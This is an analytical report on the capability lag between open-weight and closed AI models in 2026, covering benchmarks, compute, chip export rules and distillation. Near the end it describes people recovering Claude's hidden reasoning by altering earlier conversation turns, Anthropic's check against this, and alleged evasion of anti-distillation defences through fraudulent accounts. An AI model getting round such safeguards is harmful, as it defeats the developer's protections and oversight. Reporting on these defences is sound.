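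| Period in 2026 | Best open-weight model | First closed model to score higher | Lag, first to last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 26 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 (146.46) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 260 to 285 days |
| 27 January to 19 April | Kimi K2.5 (148.22) | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 173 to 255 days |
| 20 April to 28 May | Kimi K2.6 (151.60) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 153 to 191 days |

GLM-5.1 led the open-weight models from 7 to 19 April, but including it changes nothing because GPT-5 still scored slightly higher. The lag averages 213 days, or seven months, over all 148 days. This is a month longer than the study's figure, and the reason is unclear. The average score gap from the same table is about eight points, which matches the study.

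An average gap of eight points also equals six to seven months of progress at 14 or 15 points a year. Six months is therefore the better central estimate of the lag, and four months is closer to the shortest lag consistent with the scores. Both estimates may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't release all their best models.

### Timing each benchmark separately

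Another method does not need a common scale. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview was the first closed model to cross several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 was the first open-weight model to cross some of them, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. A smoothed average of many such measurements shows how the lag has changed. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, only one of those measurements counts.

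Anyone can check a single clock against the published scores, and it is easy to compare types of benchmark, such as public and private ones. However, missing data can make the lag look too long. If testers never ran the first open-weight model that could have crossed a threshold, the clock keeps running until they test a later one that does. An analyst has to judge which clocks to discard, and two careful people may disagree.

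The group with more models in the test is also more likely to cross a threshold first by chance, even if none of its models is better. If five closed models and one open-weight model all have a true score of 48% and a typical measurement error of three points, the chance that at least one closed model scores 50% or more is 77%, compared with 25% for the open-weight model. Testers usually run more closed models, so this error tends to lengthen the measured lag.

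### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The backward-looking lag is the time since closed models reached the level of today's best open-weight model. The forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to match a given closed model. Every method above measures the backward-looking lag, but defenders preparing for a new hacking skill need the forward-looking one.

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ a lot for the same models. Kimi K2.6's backward-looking lag was 153 days, measured from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to pass its level. But Gemini 3 Pro scored about two points higher than K2.6. In Epoch AI's August table, the first open-weight model to match Gemini 3 Pro was Kimi K3, whose weights came out on 27 July 2026. The forward-looking lag from Gemini 3 Pro was therefore 251 days, almost 100 days longer.

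A forward-looking lag is also unknown until an open-weight model catches up. K3 scored 157.3, short of GPT-5.4 Pro's 158.6, so the lag was still growing when K3's weights came out, 144 days after GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March. Leaving unfinished lags out of an average makes the lag look too short, because the models that take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. The threshold method avoids this by assigning each finished lag to the date of the open-weight release that ended it. The result for a given month then describes the lags that ended in that month, and later releases can't change it.

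## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Published estimates of the lag range from about two months to about ten. All of them measure past gaps, but with different tests and models. Two come from government testing units. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares a Chinese model with American ones, and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers hacking skills. Mozilla calculated another for the September edition of its report on open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

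| Date | Test | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI's ECI | Best on each day | 3 months on average |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI's ECI | Best on each day since January | 4 months on average |
| May 2026 | Nine public benchmarks, each timed separately | First to cross each threshold | 4 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | Eight private benchmarks, each timed separately | First to cross each threshold | 8 to 10 months |
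| June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index 4.1, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI's set of benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | Lambert's judgement | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |
| July 2026 | UK AISI's cyber tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | METR time horizons, fitted by Mozilla | Trend across models | 4.4 months |
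| September 2026 | Epoch AI's furniture-assembly test | Open-weight models tested | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index, in Raschka's tracker | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because methods treat near-ties differently. The average lag in Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* would be six months instead of four without the study's allowance for near-ties.

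The rise from three months to four is also uncertain. Both figures are rounded, so the real increase could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly two months. Over the same period, the average score gap grew from about seven ECI points to eight. At 15 points a year, those gaps equal 5.6 and 6.4 months of progress, so the lag probably grew, but by less than a month.

The lag also depends on the skill being tested. In UK AISI's internal cyber tests, open-weight models from January to September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones, while Epoch AI's general index showed open-weight models about three months behind in October. The seven-month figure for furniture assembly comes from a narrow test of visual and spatial reasoning that used 60 photos from three furniture builds.

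Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, but the report's estimate of 4.4 months is close to Epoch AI's. Lambert's estimate of three to five months is a judgement based on Kimi K3's launch material. It replaced a range of six to nine months that people had been debating.

### Four lags for one model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and there are at least four answers to which closed model it matched:

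| Basis for the comparison | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 19 to 61 days |
| Artificial Analysis index 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | 103 days |
| CAISI's set of benchmarks | GPT-5.2 | 187 days |
| ECI, August 2026 table | Gemini 3 Pro | 210 days |

CAISI agreed with Z.ai that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. But on PortBench, an unpublished test CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than even Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. In PortBench, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

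The last two rows are closer than the difference in days suggests. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out 23 days apart, but their scores in Epoch AI's May table differ by no more than 0.3 points. CAISI and Epoch AI therefore place GLM-5.2 at almost the same level, six to seven months behind the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, it is about three months closer.

### The lag in December 2026

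Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory, the method behind the ECI. Raschka always uses the first version of the index, so that changes to the tests don't affect the comparison. Subtracting each lag from the date of the weights gives the day on which closed models reached that level, and each of those days was a well-known launch:

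| Open-weight model | Lag at release | Closed model launched on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | GPT-4o |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | o1-preview |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | GPT-5.5 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | Claude Fable 5 |

Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed closed models by 175 days, but it was never the best open-weight model overall. For open-weight models in general, the relevant figure is K3.1 Pro's lag, which was 93 days on 3 December because Fable 5.1 had reached the same level when it came out on 1 September.

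Open-weight models look much further behind on Artificial Analysis' main index than a three-month gap suggests. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the open-weight K3.1 Pro had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On 22 November, Artificial Analysis listed K3.1 Pro at 46 and the next-best open-weight model, Tencent's Hy4, at 35.

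Most of the 18-point gap opened less than a month ago. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* gives September's best closed model 50 points, apparently on the same version of the index, so K3.1 Pro trailed it by only three. The other 15 points separate Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2, November's best closed model, which Anthropic released five days after K3.1 Pro's weights came out. That 15-point jump doesn't affect the lag.

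Changes to the main index have also widened the gap between models that did not change. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 57 points and Claude Fable 5 60. By September it was using version 4.3 of the index, which gave K3 44 and Fable 5 50, doubling the gap to six points, according to results reproduced by The Code. The current version gives 60% of its weight to tests in which a model works through a long task with tools, such as a business project or a change to a large program (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that closed models were still ahead on complex tasks of this kind, on reasoning and on finding information in long documents, while open-weight models were at or near parity in coding, following instructions and general knowledge.

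A different test, AA-Omniscience, which measures how often models invent answers, probably explains very little of the gap, though Tom's Hardware partly blames it. Of the questions Kimi K3 couldn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 51% (Artificial Analysis), compared with 72.6% for Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis). Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, 67% against 46%. Under the current scoring weights, its higher accuracy gains it 2.1 points over K3 and its wrong answers lose it 1.1, a net advantage of one point.

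Raschka's figures are lowest on the day an open-weight model comes out. K3's lag was 95 days on 27 July and would have reached 194 days on 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, assuming no other open-weight model overtook it. The daily average from 27 July to 3 December is 129 days, or just over four months, which is much closer to the other estimates than 64 days is.

The release-day figure also depends on a large jump in score between two closed models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Ergo's 175-day lag is counted from Fable 5's launch, so Fable 5 must have scored at least as high as Ergo (323) but lower than K3.1 Pro (337). If closed models had improved smoothly instead of in steps, they would have reached 337 between Fable 5's launch on 9 June and Fable 5.1's on 1 September, and K3.1 Pro's lag at release would have been between 64 and 148 days.

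The ECI might give K3.1 Pro a longer lag than Raschka's index does. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index but at least 144 days behind on the ECI. If the gap between the indexes is the same for K3.1 Pro, its lag on 3 December was at least 142 days on the ECI, compared with 93 on Raschka's index. Three to five months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in general capability in early December, if it is measured mostly with public tests.

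Tom's Hardware's figure of up to nine months is a projection of how large the gap could become if closed developers make distillation harder. The article also presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, but that figure applies only to cyber skills.

### Training towards public tests

When 17 benchmarks were timed separately, open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones. The most likely reason is that open-weight developers train towards tests they can see. They may fail to remove published questions from the training data or train on very similar tasks. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, describes a market in which leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training tasks, and trailing laboratories later buy the same tasks at a steep discount. A company can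 commission tasks that resemble a single test in the Artificial Analysis index.

Developers also choose which results to publish. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) compared Kimi K3 with closed models on the 35 benchmarks that its developer, Moonshot, reported. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Sol had been public for one week, so by this count K3 had essentially no lag behind OpenAI. On the independent indexes, it was three to five months behind the frontier.

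CAISI's results offer a check on a single model, GLM-5.2. It passed 75.3% of the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 41.7% in the private PortBench. Percentages are hard to compare between an easy test and a hard one, so the last two columns give odds, or passes per failure.

| Closed model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, public | Odds relative to GLM-5.2, private |
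|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% | 2.2 times | 2.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% | 1.4 times | 5.0 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% | 2.8 times | 5.6 times |

GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than GLM-5.2 on the public test but much better on the private one. Mythos Preview showed the same pattern less strongly, while Opus 4.8 had the same lead on both tests. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview may be unusually good at translating programs, so one private test isn't enough to determine how much practice on public tests raised GLM-5.2's scores.

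The private benchmarks in the larger comparison also differ from the public ones in content, because they include all three of its reasoning benchmarks. Part of the eight to ten months may therefore be a lag in reasoning that would also appear on public reasoning tests. OpenAI has also had access to questions from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and that access could have raised closed models' scores and made the lag look longer.

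A company whose work doesn't resemble any published test should expect a lag closer to the one measured on private tests, which in May was almost twice the lag on public tests. If that ratio still holds, December's lag of three to five months on public tests implies roughly five to nine months on private ones.

### Faulty hosting

The lag can look longer than it is when hosting companies set up open-weight models incorrectly. Private tests are especially prone to this error because testers use outside hosts to keep the questions from the developer.

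Artificial Analysis (2026) ran models' official weights on its own machines and compared the results with those of commercial hosts. For GLM-5.2, the worst hosts scored no more than half as high as the official weights on hard science questions because they cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. On a test of software tool use, some hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 22%, compared with 37% for the official weights. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the official weights.

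Even a smaller error can noticeably change the lag. In the earlier example, a fall from 60% to 55% on WeirdML lowers the estimate of a model's capability by 2.6 ECI points, which is 63 days of progress at 15 points a year. The effect on the model's overall score would be smaller if its other results were sound.

Faulty hosting can't explain the whole lag, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and still found it six months behind. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to rule out mistakes. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics problems, without which scores were 5% to 10% lower. UK AISI made less effort to get the best out of the models and says its tests probably underestimate open-weight ones slightly.

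### Closed models that the public can't use

Almost every estimate compares open-weight models with the best publicly available closed models, but developers often have better ones internally. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, 105 days before the public could use Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days after Fable 5's launch. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5 in February, Ergo was 280 days, or about nine months, behind Anthropic's internal model.

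Mythos is an extreme case because Anthropic held it back for safety reasons. If a closed model reaches the public a month after the developer's staff begin using it, the delay adds only a month to the lag. Outsiders seldom know how long this delay is, and may not be able to test the model at all. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it publicly.

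The same article describes how safeguards can lower a public model's score. Fable 5 had a filter for risky requests, and testers could have the older Opus 4.8 answer the requests it blocked. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of the tasks. If Opus scored 20 points lower than Fable would have on those tasks, the substitution lowered Fable's overall score by 1.6 points, about half the size of its three-point lead over Kimi K3 in July.

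A government order can also remove a model from the comparison. On 16 June, Fable 5 led the index with 60 points but was offline because of the American export controls, according to Artificial Analysis. The best available closed model was Opus 4.8, with 56, and the best open-weight models in the results had 44. The gap was therefore 12 points, or 16 with Fable 5 included.

A company choosing a model to buy needs to know the lag behind public models. The lag behind unreleased models is more relevant to an official who wants to know how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones, and published estimates probably understate it by a few weeks to several months. Chinese laboratories may also have unreleased models, which would offset some of the difference.

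### Launch dates used as weights dates

Dating an open-weight model from the launch of its online service, rather than the release of its weights, makes the lag look shorter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag would be 52 days instead of 64. Chinese developers publish weights soon after launch, which limits the error to about two weeks, but it can exceed three months for an American developer that announces a model long before publishing the weights.

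Dating a closed model from its announcement is the opposite mistake. For o3, the announcement came 117 days before the release, so using it would raise DeepSeek-V3.2's lag on the ECI on 1 January 2026 from 260 days to 377.

### When an open-weight model is good enough

Many users need a model that is good enough for a particular job, not the best one available. RedMonk treats the new Claude Opus and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as one possible standard for "good enough" because they were far more useful than their predecessors. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of the analysis, RedMonk concludes that open-weight models reached this standard in April 2026, or July at the latest.

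The ECI supports the earlier date. In the May table, Claude Opus 4.5 has 149.89 points. GLM-5.1 narrowly passed it on 7 April 2026, with 149.94, and Kimi K2.6 passed it clearly on 20 April, with 151.60. Open-weight models took about five months to catch up with Opus 4.5. Since then, anyone whose work Opus 4.5 could do has had an open-weight alternative, regardless of what closed developers have released.

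### The price of a finished task

Open-weight models usually cost less per token, but some use many more tokens to do the same work. The cost of a whole task is therefore a better guide. These figures are from Artificial Analysis' tests in mid-July and late July, except for DeepSeek's, which come from a chart that Willison published in August:

| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
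| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 56 | $1.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open-weight) | 50 | About $0.03 |

Kimi K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5 but only 10% less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher. In a test of long office projects, K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 and produced an average of 120,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6, according to Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek's model was much cheaper than K3 and could attempt more than 90 tasks for the price of one on Fable 5.

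Whether that saving is worth having depends on what a failure costs. Suppose DeepSeek's model succeeds on 60% of a company's tasks and Fable 5 on 90% (these rates are invented), and an employee has to check every attempt. If a check costs c dollars and the model tries again after each failure, the average cost of a correct result is:

DeepSeek: (0.03 + c)/0.6

Fable 5: (2.75 + c)/0.9

The two models cost the same per correct result when c is about $5.40. If software can check the work for a few cents, DeepSeek's model is much cheaper. If an employee who costs $60 an hour needs ten minutes for each check, c is $10 and a correct result costs $16.72 with DeepSeek and $14.17 with Fable 5. The calculation assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. In practice a model may keep failing at the same hard task, which would favour Fable 5 further.

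### Usage

Open-weight models' share of all tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, rose from about a third in late 2025 to more than half by mid-2026, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a summary of Mozilla's July report. The five most used models in June were all open-weight. DeepSeek V4 Flash came first with 18.4 trillion tokens, about twice as many as the leading closed model, Claude Opus 4.7. In August, eight of the top ten were open-weight, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies.

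Use of Chinese models grew especially fast that summer. Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that OpenRouter's customers used models from the top American and Chinese labs about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds while use of the Chinese ones tripled, reaching about 1.8 times as many tokens as the American models.

Token counts exaggerate how much people rely on open-weight models, partly because those models can need more tokens for the same task. Business Standard reports that open-weight models led on OpenRouter in tokens but not in number of requests. Developers of closed models took 96% of the money spent on models on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware. That was before most of the growth in open-weight use, so the share may since have fallen. OpenRouter's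 customers are also a poor sample of all users, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model.

A survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData found that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among teams using closed models, 63% had got them into a finished product, compared with 51% of teams using open models.

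The difference was largest in big companies, where 73% of teams with closed models had got that far, compared with 57% of teams with open ones. In small companies the figures were almost equal, at 54% and 53%. @IT reports that Mozilla blames a lack of trust and of tools for running open models, rather than the models' capability. The survey only partly supports this, because insufficient performance was the problem that most distinguished developers who had given up on open models from those who kept using them.

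### The hardware that Kimi K3 needs

The lags above describe models running in data centres. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3, and Mozilla's configuration matches that. The developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, give a lower minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, but say that a service with many users needs several groups of machines. Users who run K3 through a hosting company instead give up some of the privacy and control that make open weights attractive.

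Smaller models fit on ordinary equipment but are much weaker. In Mozilla's September data, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server scored 52.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, ten points below the top model. The best that fitted on a single chip scored 40, which was 23 points below the top. Even that chip may be expensive. Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, for example, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's graphics card has.

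By November, two of the better small models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Mini, each scored 20 on the current index, compared with 47 for K3.1 Pro and 65 for Fable 5.2. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year. For someone who wants to run a model at home, the lag will probably be closer to a year than to K3.1 Pro's 93 days.

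## What widens or narrows the gap

In early December 2026, the best open-weight models were three to five months behind closed ones on public tests, although open-weight developers had far fewer chips. The lag depends on how much computing power each side has and how much capability each gets out of it. A developer can also change the lag immediately by publishing or withholding a model's weights.

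### Computing power

Researchers measure the computation in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations the chips perform. A common rule of thumb is that each token takes six operations for every parameter the model uses to process it, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and that its main training run covered 15.5 trillion tokens. The run therefore took 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

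| Model | Access | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| o1 | Closed | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative) |
| Kimi K2 | Open-weight | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

R1 came close to o1 on some tests with about a tenth of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Grok 4 took about 170 times as much computing power to train as K2, which came out in the same month. Epoch AI lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known but thinks it was probably inefficient for its size.

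Kimi K3 uses 104.2 billion parameters per token, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If Moonshot trained it on as many tokens as K2, training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, 3.3 times as much as K2. Moonshot also says K3's design and training methods get about 2.5 times as much out of each operation. Together, the two changes would be equivalent to training K2 with about eight times as much compute.

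Closed developers are also increasing their computing power, and from a much higher level. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At those rates, a leader's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. By a rough calculation, a follower with a tenth of the chips and equally good methods would reach the leader's current level after ln 10/ln 15 = 0.85 years, or about ten months.

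The lag on public tests is three to five months, during which the leader's effective computing power grows by a factor of 2.0 to 3.1. To stay that close with a tenth of the leader's chips, followers must get three to five times as much capability from each operation. If the lag on private tests is five to nine months, they need to get only 1.3 to 3.2 times as much. Training towards public tests therefore probably explains part of the followers' apparent efficiency, and the rest has to come from copying, distillation or better research.

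Followers may also be able to use a larger share of their chips for training. Interconnects points out that Chinese companies have had fewer customers to serve, though that was changing by July, when demand for K3 forced Moonshot to pause new subscriptions.

### Renting chips abroad

Nvidia has needed an American licence to ship its H100 chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has also required a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide.

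An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 750 H100s would need 116 days to repeat Kimi K2's main training run and more than a year to perform K3's estimated 10²⁵ FLOP. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A company could perhaps still rent smaller amounts of computing power in several places for experiments, but splitting a large training run this way would be harder. The rule also covers chips that someone else uses to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centres already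 serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes the effect on two companies, including Zhipu (also called Z.ai). Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November, but instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. One source said the new rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

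The rule can't have caused the original delay, because it took effect in the month of the planned launch and gives existing services a three-month grace period. The same source blamed that delay partly on closed developers' defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware attributes the original delay to reduced access to chips, though that better explains a possible further delay.

Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training chips and prefers foreign providers. It released K2, K2.5 and K3 six months apart, and that pace would put K4 in January 2027. A source estimated that K4 could slip to about mid-2027, and said Moonshot expected intervals of a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing. Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe, so it may keep some of that computing. It can also keep upgrading K3 in the meantime, as it did with K3.1 Pro, so forecasts of when "the next Kimi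 model" will be released are less affected than forecasts for K4.

Chinese chips are so far a poor substitute for Nvidia's. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). DeepSeek is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips again. But figures in Tom's Hardware suggest that Nvidia's Rubin chip performs about 18 to 25 times as many low-precision calculations a second as Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT and has twice the memory.

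### Copying methods

Once one developer has shown that a new method works, others can skip much of the search for it. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outline of the design built a similar system within seven months. The team's system scored about 80% on one accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%, and Epoch AI's estimates suggest it needed about half the computing power. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of o1's release.

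Published methods can spread almost as quickly. Researchers introduced an efficient design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024. By mid-2026 Moonshot had built a version of it into K3, and Alibaba's latest Qwen models used a related design.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that the gap repeatedly widens when a closed developer finds a new approach, then closes as others work out what it did. In their tests, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current era of agents. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

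The halving depends on which model starts the current era. Starting with GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests and which open-weight models took six months to pass, the gap falls by about 30%, from 8.5 months to six. Three eras are also too few to establish a trend. The cycle itself is more convincing, because o1 and the later coding agents each gave closed developers a clear lead that followers then reduced.

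Closed labs can also copy open-weight ones, which limits how much copying can narrow the gap. Moonshot has published the code for K3's new attention design and for the system that runs its practice tasks, so OpenAI and Anthropic can use both. A follower also needs time to work out which details matter and then train a model, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. It doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

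### What distillation can and cannot transfer

To distil another company's model, a developer sends it many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The most useful answers include the reasoning, because they show how to break a problem into steps and recover from mistakes. Without those examples, the developer's model would need far more trial and error to find approaches that work.

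Distillation needs little data compared with a main training run. DeepSeek's researchers distilled R1 into smaller models using about four billion tokens, roughly a four-thousandth of the data in Kimi K2's main run. The results depended heavily on the size of the smaller model:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (advanced science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
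| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest distilled model kept about 90% of R1's score on both tests, while the smallest kept less than half. Distilled models also tend to do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. A developer can't distil a model it has no access to, such as Claude Mythos Preview. Even with access, it still needs a strong model of its own and a system for learning by trial and error.

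Epoch AI calls the evidence on distillation's overall benefit patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. That is similar to the three- to fivefold advantage that followers seem to have on public tests. But copied methods and training towards tests could also produce that advantage, so the similarity doesn't show that distillation is the cause.

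### What closed developers allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported much larger numbers:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges alleged | Average per day |
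|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says that in some of these exchanges, Zhipu used Claude to grade its own models' answers and filter training data, and Alibaba used it in research on model design. These uses could improve a model without training it to imitate Claude's answers.

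Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented its replies as their own models'. If so, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's service might have measured Claude on some questions. Testers can rule this out by running the downloaded weights themselves. Anthropic doesn't say that any published test was affected.

Moonshot has denied that distillation explains K3's performance. In July it told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Interconnects also judged from K3's launch material that distilling closed American models contributed relatively little.

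Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and outsiders can't inspect its account records, but other evidence supports its claim. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies accused six Chinese companies of systematically extracting data from American models since 2024, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Reuters journalists reached a similar conclusion after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026).

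Chinese developers therefore probably distil American models, but almost nothing is known about how much of their progress this explains. Alibaba accounts for about 80% of the alleged exchanges in the table, yet in July Interconnects ranked its best model well below Moonshot's and Zhipu's. scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025, but couldn't tell whether this was due to distillation, training towards tests, the ease of following a leader, or luck. To measure the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the American model's outputs, and nobody has published such a test for a leading Chinese model.

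### Defences added in 2026

Closed developers can block suspicious accounts or make a model's answers less useful for training. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it strengthened its programs that detect distillation. Claude now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. People had found ways to recover the hidden reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation, so Anthropic added a check for such changes and called the check preserved thinking.

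According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the check on Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 applied only to API accounts created since 31 August, but Anthropic extended it to every API account with Fable 5.2. On several of the newest models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it in a later request, so a developer can't easily carry on with a new account after Anthropic bans the old one.

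In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (July 2026) doubted that enforcement against distillation would work. Chinese students, programmers and companies buy access to Claude through resellers at 70% to 90% below the official price, and some resellers also sell records of the conversations. Distillation is a by-product of that trade, so it will continue as long as the trade is profitable.

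Reuters' sources say both Zhipu and Moonshot have slowed down, which suggests that the later defences have had more effect than Uren expected. But Moonshot has reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models instead. Anthropic also says Zhipu gave up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another company's model. One company's defences therefore help less than its own results suggest, because a follower can use the best model that is still easy to distil.

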